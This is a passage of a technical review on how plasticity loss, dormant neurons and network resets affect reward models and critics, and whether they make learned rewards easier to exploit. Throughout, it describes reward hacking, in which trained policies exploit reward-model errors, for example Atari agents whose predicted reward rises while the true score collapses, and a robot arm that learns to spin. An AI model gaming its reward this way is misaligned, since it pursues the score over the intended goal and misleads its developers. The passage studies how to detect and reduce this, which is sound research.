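The table uses $g = 1$. Halving $p$ from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies the long-run error by six. A frozen reward model has $p = 0$ regardless of its plasticity, so slow repair can't explain why one frozen reward model is easier to exploit than another.

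The evidence is mixed on whether dormant networks learn new targets more slowly. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the dormancy score, Sokar and colleagues trained a game-playing network with many dormant neurons to copy a better one. Its performance declined during training, while a randomly initialized network given the same task kept improving. But in He's experiment, a heavily dormant network learned an unrelated function about as well as a fresh one. Both results could fit He's account, because copying a better player, like retraining a reward model, is a smaller change of task than fitting an unrelated function.

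There is better evidence that correcting the reward model matters. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on maths problems, using a reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer. With the reward model frozen, the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. When they updated the reward model throughout training, accuracy rose to 42.7% instead. The reward model's own accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7%, so the updates did no visible damage, although training covered only ten passes over 10,000 problems. The updates also relied on a rule-based checker that was right 96% of the time when it accepted an answer, and most tasks that need a reward model have no such checker.

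Retraining can fail for reasons unrelated to plasticity. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator while continually refitting the final layers of its reward model. The generator's motion score first rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then fell to between 17 and 19 as the generator collapsed into making nearly static videos. Su and colleagues then changed the generator's objective so that it only had to match the score of a comparable real video and keep its features close to that video's. With this change, the motion score was 87 at step 600, although one of the two earlier runs recorded its collapse only at step 750. They didn't measure plasticity, but changing the generator's objective would not have helped if the reward model's inability to learn had been the only problem.

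Repair can also slow down because of how developers mix old and new data. Suppose they add each batch of comparisons to a growing pool and continue from weights that already minimize the loss on the old pool. The old data then contribute no gradient at first. If the pool now holds $k$ equal batches, the first gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive this result for critics in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, with a second term for targets that shift as the critic's own predictions change. A reward model's labels don't shift this way, so only the $1/k$ term would remain. By the tenth round, the new comparisons would supply a tenth of the gradient they would supply alone, though Adam's rescaling of gradients would offset some of this reduction. Wu and colleagues propose sampling recent data more often,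 with weights that fall linearly with age. With ten batches weighted from 1.0 down to 0.1, the newest batch would supply 18% of the training data instead of 10%.

A test of slow repair should therefore train an old reward model and a fresh copy of its original pretrained network on the same comparisons in the same proportions. If training removes the same share of known exploits from both, lost plasticity is not slowing the repair. The test should also include new policies and long training runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired reward functions performed almost optimally in three simulated tasks. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

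### Saturated neurons and a saturated loss

The preference loss also has a flat region, which is easy to confuse with neuron saturation. If the preferred response scores $d$ points higher than the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its slope with respect to $d$ has size $1-\sigma(d)$. That size is 1 minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice.

| Lead of the preferred response | Predicted probability | Size of the gradient |
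|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 |

The loss is nearly flat only for pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly and with confidence. When an exploit outscores a better response, the pair is at the other end of the table, where the gradient approaches its maximum of 1. Saturation of the loss therefore does not stop the reward model from learning from such a pair once an annotator has labelled it.

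Saturated neurons can keep a reward model from correcting pairs it ranks wrongly. For a pair ranked wrongly by 2 points, a tanh neuron with a slope of 0.01 reduces the gradient from 0.88 to about 0.009. A working neuron with a slope of 1 would get a larger gradient, 0.12, from a pair the model already ranks correctly by 2 points. The average gradient during training falls both when neurons saturate and when the loss flattens on correctly ranked pairs. An experimenter can tell the two apart by measuring gradients only on wrongly ranked pairs, where the loss is never flat.

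### Features too coarse to separate responses

A wrongly ranked pair can still produce a weak gradient if its two responses have similar features. A typical language reward model computes its score as $r = v \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of features from the last layer, $v$ holds the final weights and $b$ is a constant. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for $v$ has size

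$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the features of the preferred and the other response. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper limit of the same form under a smoothness assumption. Suppose the reward model ranks one pair wrongly by 0.1 points and the features are 0.1 apart. The gradient for the final weights is $0.525 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A second pair, ranked correctly by 2 points with features 2 apart, gives $0.119 \times 2 = 0.24$. The pair that needs no correction changes the final weights more than four times as much.

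Xie and colleagues found this pattern in a standard set of test comparisons. Pairs of answers to reasoning problems had the most similar features and the weakest gradients, even though a single logical mistake can make one answer worthless. Dividing each pair's loss by its feature distance, measured relative to a running average, improved results on these pairs by over 5%.

Lost plasticity could make exploitation easier, since silent neurons and a low feature rank make features more alike. The gap between two scores can't exceed $\lVert v \rVert$ times the distance between the features, so a reward model that gives a sound proof and a subtly broken one the same features must also give them the same score. The policy then gets no extra reward for a sound proof. This can happen in a frozen reward model, and the similar features would also slow retraining, because such pairs produce weak gradients.

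*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) provides some support from policies trained with PPO. It found that the features of different situations increasingly point in the same direction as the feature rank collapses or neurons die. It also reports that the link between features and performance holds mainly around the point of collapse, so a moderate number of dormant neurons may do little harm of this kind.

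A reward model that barely separates responses could also give the policy too little signal to exploit the model's errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that optimization can be very slow if a reward model gives a policy's responses similar scores, even when it ranks every response correctly, so coarse features would delay exploitation. But some training algorithms rescale the scores. GRPO, which Hong and colleagues used, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Two responses with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same training signal as two with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. If the small difference is an error, this rescaling amplifies it.

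An experimenter could test the effect of coarse features by measuring the distance between the features of good responses and known exploits as dormancy rises. If the distance doesn't shrink, coarse features can't explain any increase in exploitation. Counting dormant neurons would not be enough, because feature rank can collapse even when very few neurons are dormant. This happened with layer normalization when Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on several small grid-world tasks at once. In their simplest architecture, the average score on five tasks was 0.33 with layer normalization and 0.65 without it.

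### Overfitting to the first comparisons

A reward model's first comparisons come from an early policy. Suppose the longer response is usually better at that stage, and the model fits this pattern very closely. Later comparisons in which padded responses lose may then change its scores too little, so the policy learns to pad. This would be primacy bias, which, unlike other causes of slow correction, depends on the order of the data. If primacy bias is the cause, a reward model trained on the same comparisons in shuffled order should be harder to exploit.

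Nikishin and colleagues showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that too much training on an agent's first interactions can ruin its later learning. The damaged agent still collected data good enough to learn from, but it could not use them.

The closest parallel to a reward model is probably a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. The policy trains on these predictions, so errors in the world model mislead it directly. Qiao, Lyu and Li (*Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, 2023) found that updating a world model five or ten times as often as usual hurt performance on a simulated hopping task. When they kept the higher update rate but collected the initial data with a trained policy instead of a random one, the world model's errors were smaller and the agent learned faster. This suggests that the random early data had caused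 part of the harm.

Resetting the agent made performance worse, but regularly resetting the last two hidden layers of the world model improved it on three of four movement tasks. The reset world models also fitted recent data better. These results are a reason to look for primacy bias in the network that supplies the training signal. However, a world model learns from outcomes it can observe directly, while a reward model learns from noisy human choices. Most language reward models also start from a pretrained network, so a reset could erase useful knowledge along with the bias.

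### Fewer neurons as protection

Some of what a reward model learns is misleading, so losing the capacity to learn it could make the model harder to exploit. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on preferences between simulated robot movements. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, the reward model ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to spin very fast. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policy. A larger reward network fitted the training data better but did worse on the situations that the optimized policy reached.

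A network with many dormant neurons may have too little capacity to fit such cues. Dormancy would then act as regularization, a limit on the network that reduces overfitting. Dormant neurons did appear to protect against overoptimization in one image-generation experiment. But Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to exploit, which is evidence against the idea that less capacity is generally safer. Pretraining may explain why this finding conflicts with that of Tien and colleagues, since a larger pretrained language model probably has better features as well as more capacity.

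Which information a network loses also matters. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard other information about the response, and reports less reward hacking as a result. No comparable objective determines which neurons become dormant, so dormancy could remove a useful cue as easily as a misleading one. An experimenter could test this by silencing random neurons in a healthy, frozen reward model and then optimizing a policy against it. If the gold score peaks earlier and lower than with the intact model, losing neurons at random does not protect against exploitation.

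### Sparse networks

Removing connections before training also limits a network, but differently from dormancy. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has 10,000 weights. If a developer removes 80% of them at random, each neuron keeps about 20 inputs, and the layer can still produce up to 100 independent features. If 80 neurons become dormant instead, the same number of weights remains in use, but the layer can produce at most 20 independent features.

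*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested random pruning on difficult simulated movement tasks. In large unpruned networks, more of the critic's neurons went dormant and its gradients collapsed late in training. Large pruned networks mostly avoided both problems, and their returns were up to 40% higher. Resets helped the large unpruned networks but not the pruned ones, which suggests that the pruned ones had kept their plasticity. Heavy pruning hurt networks of the default size, so the benefit depended on spare capacity.

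In Todorov and colleagues' experiments, gradual pruning raised the simplest architecture's average score on five tasks from 0.65 to 0.81 and left fewer neurons dormant. In an architecture designed to keep the features of different tasks separate, another sparse method also reduced dormancy, but the score fell from 0.84 to 0.78. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) started with a fifth of a full network and added connections during training. Growth alone kept more neurons active and improved performance, and also removing dormant neurons helped further.

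In all three studies the environment supplied the true reward, so none of them measured exploitation of a reward model. They do show that a network can have far fewer weights without having many dormant neurons. If having fewer weights protects a reward model, a developer could get that protection by pruning the model, without the slower learning that may come with dormancy.

Dormant neurons could also make a frozen reward model safer but leave a regularly retrained one with more errors after each retraining, because they could both reduce new errors and slow repair. In the slow-repair model, suppose dormancy halves the new error in each round, $g$, from 1 to 0.5, and the fraction that retraining removes, $p$, from 0.8 to 0.4. In the long run, the error just before retraining is $g/p$, which is 1.25 in both cases, but the error just after retraining rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If the reward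 model is frozen, there is no repair to slow, so errors build up half as fast.

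## Network resets and what they do to critics

Researchers have tested resets much more thoroughly on critics than on reward models. In many robot-control algorithms, the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it exploits the critic's errors much as a chatbot's policy exploits a reward model's errors. Some of the reset experiments also measured how much the critic overestimated returns.

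### How far a critic resembles a reward model

Most of the experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for tasks such as making a simulated robot walk. Its critic predicts $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that the policy will collect from state $s$ onward if it first takes action $a$, with later rewards counting slightly less. SAC then adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high $Q(s,a)$, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The critics in ordinary RLHF resemble a reward model less, because PPO uses its critic only as a point of comparison.

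Maximizing an imperfect estimate favours actions that the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 50, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten predictions will be about 57.7 on average. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) attributes critics' tendency to overestimate to this kind of exploitation. A reward model's score can exceed the true quality of a policy's responses for the same reason.

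The two networks learn differently, however. A reward model learns from annotators' choices, which don't depend on its own scores, while a critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the policy would choose there, and $\bar{Q}$ a slowly updated copy of the critic. The discount factor $\gamma$ is often 0.99. If the copy overrates $a'$ by 10 points, the target for the previous action is 9.9 points too high. Because the policy prefers actions with high predictions, overrated actions enter the targets more often than underrated ones. A critic's errors can therefore feed on themselves until its predictions exceed any reward available, and a reward model has no such loop.

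Moving targets also seem to be the main reason that a critic's neurons go dormant. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and colleagues trained game-playing networks on a fixed dataset, and dormant neurons still accumulated. When they replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant neurons fell. The number also fell in an image classifier with fixed labels, but rose sharply each time they shuffled the labels. When developers retrain a reward model on a growing set of comparisons, the inputs change but the old labels stay the same, so the model's neurons may go dormant more slowly than a critic's.

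### Full and last-layer resets

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes an extreme test of the harm that early training can do. A SAC agent collected 100 data points on a task in which a four-legged robot has to run. The researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to normal training with one update per step. After almost a million more steps, this "heavily primed" agent had still not recovered.

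The remedy they proposed is to return some or all of the weights to new random values at fixed intervals and continue training on the stored experience, known as the replay buffer. How much they reset depended on the agent:

- For SAC, they reset the policy and the critics completely every 200,000 steps.
- For DrQ, which learns similar tasks from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers at the same interval.
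- For SPR, which plays Atari video games, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the early layers may matter more in Atari games, where an agent has to learn useful features from the screen. With resets, the interquartile mean score, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs, rose from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ. For SPR it rose from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is human performance. The 95% intervals overlapped for SAC (389 to 609 without resets and 549 to 753 with them) but not for the other two agents. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and they more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step.

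An agent's performance drops after each reset and usually recovers quickly, because the new weights can learn from everything in the buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer was very harmful. *AltNet* (2025) describes the drops as sharp, and as significant even in a scheme that keeps several networks and resets one at a time, since the newly reset network can still choose actions. A reward model's developer could avoid this problem by retraining the reset network on all stored comparisons before using its scores to train a policy. If the reward model was pretrained, it would also make sense to reset it to the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

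### Methods that keep more of the network

Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced for the warm-start problem, multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. With a factor of 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus noise. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the shrinking alone would rescale all predictions equally, so an exploit that outscored a good response would still outscore it. Only the noise or later training could reverse their order.

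ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, resets individual neurons. At regular intervals it finds neurons with a dormancy score at or below a threshold, gives them new random incoming weights, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the threshold is zero, the reset doesn't change the network's output, because these neurons contributed nothing before it and contribute nothing immediately after. On 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates, ReDo scored higher than either periodic last-layer resets or a penalty on large weights. Resetting random or highly active neurons instead made performance collapse. In another test, permanently removing neurons as they went dormant didn't affect performance, so they were not distorting the network's predictions. ReDo's benefit therefore probably comes from what the recycled neurons learn.

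Plasticity injection preserves even more. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, freeze the network's final layers, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialized set. Only one copy learns. The prediction becomes

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta_1'}(x) - h_{\theta_2'}(x)$$

where $x$ stands for the features from the earlier layers, which continue to learn, and $\theta_1'$ are the weights of the copy that learns. At first the two copies cancel out, so the prediction stays exactly the same. Suppose the old layers score an exploit at 3.0 when it deserves 1.0, and both copies return 0.2. The total is still 3.0. To correct it, training has to bring the first copy's output down to −1.8.

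| Method | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The stored data | Everything the network has learned |
| Last-layer reset | The stored data and the early features | The mapping from features to predictions |
| Shrink-and-perturb | The rough pattern of the weights | Their scale and fine detail |
| ReDo | The active neurons and almost all of the output | The weights of dormant neurons |
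| Plasticity injection | All predictions, including wrong ones | Nothing at first, but it adds frozen layers to store and run |

If a reward model overrates a response, a full reset erases that error immediately, though retraining on the same data may bring it back. ReDo and plasticity injection leave the error in place and can only make it easier to correct. An experimenter could compare these methods to test whether a reset helps by removing errors or by restoring plasticity.

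Nikishin and colleagues tested injection on 57 Atari games, usually applying it once, a quarter of the way through training. The aggregate score was about 20% higher than with the other methods they tried for restoring plasticity during training. Last-layer resets and shrink-and-perturb made no significant difference. In Phoenix, injection doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving, but in Assault it changed nothing because the agent was stuck for another reason. It had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

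### A comparison of 64 designs

Nauman and colleagues compared resets with methods designed specifically to prevent overestimation. They started with SAC and chose nine additions, three each for overestimation, lost plasticity and overfitting. The plasticity methods were full resets, an activation function that also passes on the negative part of each neuron's sum, and an optimizer designed to find flatter regions of the loss. The overfitting methods were layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how much a layer can amplify its input) and a penalty on large weights.

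The three methods for overestimation all make the critic more pessimistic. They train two critics and use

$$Q_\beta = Q_\mu - \beta\,Q_\sigma$$

where $Q_\mu$ is the mean of the two predictions and $Q_\sigma$ their standard deviation. If the critics predict 60 and 50, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation 5. With $\beta = 1$ the estimate is 50, which is simply the lower of the two. This is clipped double Q-learning, which most modern algorithms of this kind use. The other two methods, TOP and GPL, adjust $\beta$ during training.

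The researchers used one method or none for each problem, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ designs. They ran every design with 10 random seeds on 14 tasks, with either 2 or 16 updates per step. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly locomotion, and seven from Meta-World, in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The researchers defined overestimation as the critic's prediction minus the actual value, which they estimated by averaging five runs of the policy from the same point.

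Layer normalization and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than any of the three methods designed to do so. Full resets were also particularly effective, and often changed measures of overestimation and overfitting more than methods aimed at those problems. Resets were the most reliable way to raise returns across the two benchmarks when agents made 16 updates per step. Adding pessimism often lowered returns in agents that already had normalization or resets.

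That last finding seems to conflict with the experiments by Coste and colleagues, in which using the lowest of five reward-model scores protected against overoptimization. The difference may come from a feedback loop that a frozen reward model doesn't have. A pessimistic critic's low estimates feed into its own training targets, and a policy that avoids underrated actions collects no data that could correct those estimates.

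The best method and the strongest predictor of returns both depended on the type of task. The researchers treated two simulated-dog tasks separately because these are much harder than the rest.

| Tasks | Most effective methods | Measures most closely tied to low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite without the dog | Layer normalization, with resets at 16 updates per step | Overestimation, with dormant neurons also strongly linked |
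| Dog tasks | Layer normalization, with resets at 16 updates per step | Size of the critic's gradients |
| Meta-World | Spectral normalization, especially at 16 updates per step | Overestimation, then the sizes of the critic's gradients and weights |

There were exceptions within each group. In Reach, an easy Meta-World task, agents with more dormant neurons did better. In many Meta-World tasks, the successful runs formed two clusters, one whose critics overestimated and one whose critics underestimated by a similar amount. Layer normalization did very poorly on Meta-World. In a small check with agents that learn from images, resets raised the score on a hopping task from 75 to 136 but lowered the score on a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright from 173 to 52. That check used three seeds, and its agents made one update per step, a setting in which resets usually help less.

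An additional experiment with ReDo addresses dormancy more directly. Outside the dog tasks, ReDo reduced both dormant neurons and overestimation, although its returns were lower than with full resets. Dormant neurons may therefore have contributed to the critic's errors, but ReDo also reduced the size of the critic's gradients, which could explain the improvement instead. Sokar and colleagues found that ReDo outperformed resets in Atari games, but their resets covered only part of the network. In the dog tasks, some ReDo runs crashed unless they also used normalization.

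Overestimation is also different from exploitability. A critic that overestimates the value of every action by 30 points still ranks them correctly, so the policy loses nothing by following it. If a critic overestimates only one bad action, even by 3 points, the policy may choose that action. Nauman and colleagues measured the average error, which cannot distinguish these cases. The link between overestimation and low returns suggests that many of the errors misled the policy, but a weak policy also collects poor data for its critic, so the causation could run the other way.

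### Lost plasticity or runaway predictions

Resets might help critics for a reason that doesn't apply to reward models. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the damage blamed on primacy bias comes from value divergence, in which a critic's predictions grow out of control because its training targets depend on its own predictions. If so, a reset would help mainly by erasing the inflated predictions.

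A later study repeated the 2022 priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random samples and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The critic's predictions began at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. With a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true discounted reward can't exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The predictions were wrong even for the data the critic was training on, where an overfitted network should be accurate. More priming led to larger predictions and slower learning afterwards, but many agents eventually unlearned the inflated values and improved. The 2022 experiment had suggested that the damage was permanent, but in this task it was not always so.

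Hussing and colleagues think the process begins when the critic overestimates the value of actions missing from its data. These overestimates enter its training targets, and the Adam optimizer's running averages keep pushing the values up. To test this, they penalized the policy during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the data, and the critic's predictions grew much less.

They then changed the critic so that its early layers couldn't inflate the predictions. If $\phi$ is the list of features from these layers and $w$ the final weights, the new prediction is

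$$Q = w \cdot \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert \phi \rVert$ gives the features a length of 1, so the prediction's magnitude can't exceed $\lVert w \rVert$. With this change, even heavily primed agents began learning at once. Across a set of standard control tasks, normalized agents with 8 updates per step did about as well as reset agents with 32. On the dog tasks, agents with resets alone did no better than a random policy, while normalized agents did well with one update per step.

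This is strong evidence that divergence causes many of the failures, but resets still improved the normalized agents. With 32 updates per step, combining normalization with resets of both the policy and the critic gave the best average results. Resetting only the policy produced much of that gain, and resetting the critic added some more. Hussing and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining benefit comes from counteracting pessimism. On a hopping task where resets beat their method, using one critic's estimate instead of the lower of two worked even better.

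Plasticity injection is evidence for the other explanation. It leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't work by erasing inflated values, yet it improved many Atari agents. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the old outputs and weights may be undesirable when a network has diverged. The Atari agents may not have diverged, and each explanation could be right for different agents.

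Resets barely helped when Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank the policy network in SAC to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and left the critics at full size. The critics then overfitted more and tended to have more dormant neurons, but they underestimated values. Neither resetting their output layer every 50,000 steps nor normalization did much for performance. Using the mean or maximum of the two critics' predictions instead of the lower one often helped a lot. If resets work by stopping runaway predictions, they should do little here, because the predictions were already too low. But resetting the output layer also leaves dormant neurons in earlier layers untouched, so the result is weak evidence on whether restoring them would help. It does show that a critic with more dormant neurons can underestimate values.

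The most direct comparison of the two explanations dates from October 2026. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, added random noise to what SAC agents observed or did in three control tasks, and tracked plasticity and the largest predicted values separately. They measured plasticity as the share of error that a network could remove on a test task:

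$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. The targets were the network's current predictions plus random offsets, so inflated predictions did not give a critic a larger starting error.

On the four-legged running task with heavy observation noise, the predictions of ordinary SAC agents diverged and training never recovered. On a humanoid walking task with the same noise, there was no comparable divergence, and resets and normalization made little difference. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in such settings, preventing divergence matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

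Some of their results still suggest that plasticity matters. Layer normalization mainly prevented divergence and allowed some loss of plasticity, while resets kept predictions stable and preserved plasticity. Averaged over the three tasks, resets alone beat layer normalization alone at every level of observation noise, and their advantage over ordinary SAC grew with the noise. If divergence were the only problem, layer normalization should have come closer to matching resets. On the easiest task, however, noise left agents more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents performed slightly worse. Each setting had five seeds, and resets change more than plasticity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of plasticity.

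The two explanations also overlap, because runaway predictions can damage a network. Hussing and colleagues saw some critics' predictions fall suddenly from very high to very low as their features collapsed into fewer dimensions. Some of these networks recovered with new data, but others didn't. This fits Lyle and colleagues' finding that networks trained on very large targets later learn new ones less well. A reward model doesn't train on its own predictions, so it should avoid this cause of lost plasticity. It also shouldn't gain any benefit that critics get from stopping the feedback loop.

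### Resetting a world model

World models learn from observed outcomes and not from their own predictions, so in this respect they are a better guide to reward models than critics are. Qiao and colleagues got higher returns on most of their movement tasks by resetting the world model's last layers every 20,000 steps, and value divergence in the world model can't explain that improvement because of how it learns.

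They also tested the world model on data from a much better policy. For each task, they trained a separate SAC agent for a million steps and measured how well the world model predicted the agent's saved experience. World models with resets had lower errors on this data. The comparable test for a reward model would measure its accuracy on responses from a policy that has already moved far from its starting point.

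These results came from a world model that the researchers updated ten times as often as usual. With DreamerV2, a more complex system, they used a gentler reset that blends old and new weights:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = 0.2\,\phi_{\text{old}} + 0.8\,\phi_{\text{random}}$$

One study applied resets to one layer of the part of the world model that predicts the next state. With the best update rate chosen separately for training with and without resets, the score on 20 control tasks rose only from 762 to 783, and the intervals overlapped widely. Resets helped more when the world model was updated more often, which suggests that they mainly repair the effects of too much training on too little data. A reward model trained for only a few passes over its comparisons may have little of this damage to repair.

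Resets helped less as world models averaged more networks. Ensembles and resets may therefore correct some of the same errors. If so, a developer who already uses an ensemble of reward models would gain less from resetting them. Qiao and colleagues also found that resetting the last layers worked better than resetting the first layers or a random selection, probably because the early layers hold general features that remain useful. They warn that resets are difficult to apply to complex networks such as the transformers used in most language reward models.

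## Reward models trained alongside a policy in games and control tasks

In many games and simulated robot tasks, researchers train the reward model alongside the policy and update it dozens or hundreds of times as new comparisons arrive. If repeated updates make reward models lose plasticity, the effect should appear in these tasks. The simulator also supplies the true score, so researchers don't need a gold reward model to measure how much a policy loses by following the reward model's errors.

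### Comparisons that keep arriving

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models alongside policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 of these comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward.

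Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the policies did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. They explain that the policy moves into situations that the early comparisons don't cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. Loss of plasticity isn't needed to explain this failure, because the reward model had no later comparisons to learn from.

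Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models on nine games. They first trained agents with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed. When annotators kept supplying comparisons, similar divergences were only temporary, because the annotators could mark down the new behaviour once it became common.

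These reward models had plenty of opportunity to lose plasticity. After each of 500 rounds, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs. That is 50 million pairs in all, drawn from fewer than 8,000 labelled ones. But they saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback, which suggests that the reward models could still correct most exploits. The models had some protection against plasticity loss, including normalization layers, a penalty on large weights, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of returning zero. A neuron whose sum is always negative therefore still passes back 1% of the gradient, so it can recover, though perhaps slowly.

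Poor fit to the comparisons doesn't explain the exploitation either. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss stayed fairly close to the minimum possible given the number of ties. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agents played well. However, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have many ties, which are easy to fit, and a network can fit its training data and still generalize badly. Ibarz and colleagues suggest another cause: the learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and in some games a policy can exploit badly timed rewards.

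### New policies trained on old rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of retraining in more depth in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because it supplies the behaviour that annotators compare. A relearner is a new policy trained from random weights on the frozen reward model. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward. Simulated annotators chose between clips by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true reward.

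The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Every run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons, or about 40 per round. The sampler therefore took 20,000 steps between rounds with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest. For each budget, they repeated reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model, for a total of 50 relearners per budget.

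Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned lower returns. A developer who judged these reward models by their samplers' returns would have chosen the ones least suitable for training a new policy.

A relearner can do badly because it exploits the reward model, finding behaviour that the model overrates, or because it gets too little guidance to learn to run. The learned reward would be high in the first case and low in the second. The HalfCheetah results compare only true returns, which are low in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred. In the three Atari games, the predicted reward rose as the true score fell, so those agents were exploiting the reward model.

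The second task in McKinney and colleagues' study shows exploitation more clearly. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, which a wall with a narrow gap divides into two rooms, and earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers spend most of their time inside, so few comparisons cover the outside room, and a single reward network can give some cells there very high scores by accident. Over 20 seeds, some relearners trained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed.

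Averaging networks helps because their accidental errors partly cancel. In an invented example, the inside room has a reward of 10, and the outside room has 200 cells whose reward should be −1. Each network's errors in those cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 5. An outside cell beats the inside room only if its error exceeds 11, and the probability of that is about 1.4%. With one network, the chance that at least one of the 200 cells beats the inside room is about 94%. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the chance to about 0.01%. Real errors in neighbouring cells may be related, which would weaken the benefit.

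### Lost plasticity or missing data

McKinney and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah failures to the data. In an example dataset from a sampler with 8 million steps, the clips mostly show high-reward behaviour, while a dataset from a sampler with 1 million steps covers low and high rewards more evenly. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and is trained on too few examples of the transition from bad to good, so it guides a clumsy new policy poorly. The hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't vary coverage separately from the sampler's budget, and they didn't measure dormant neurons or plasticity.

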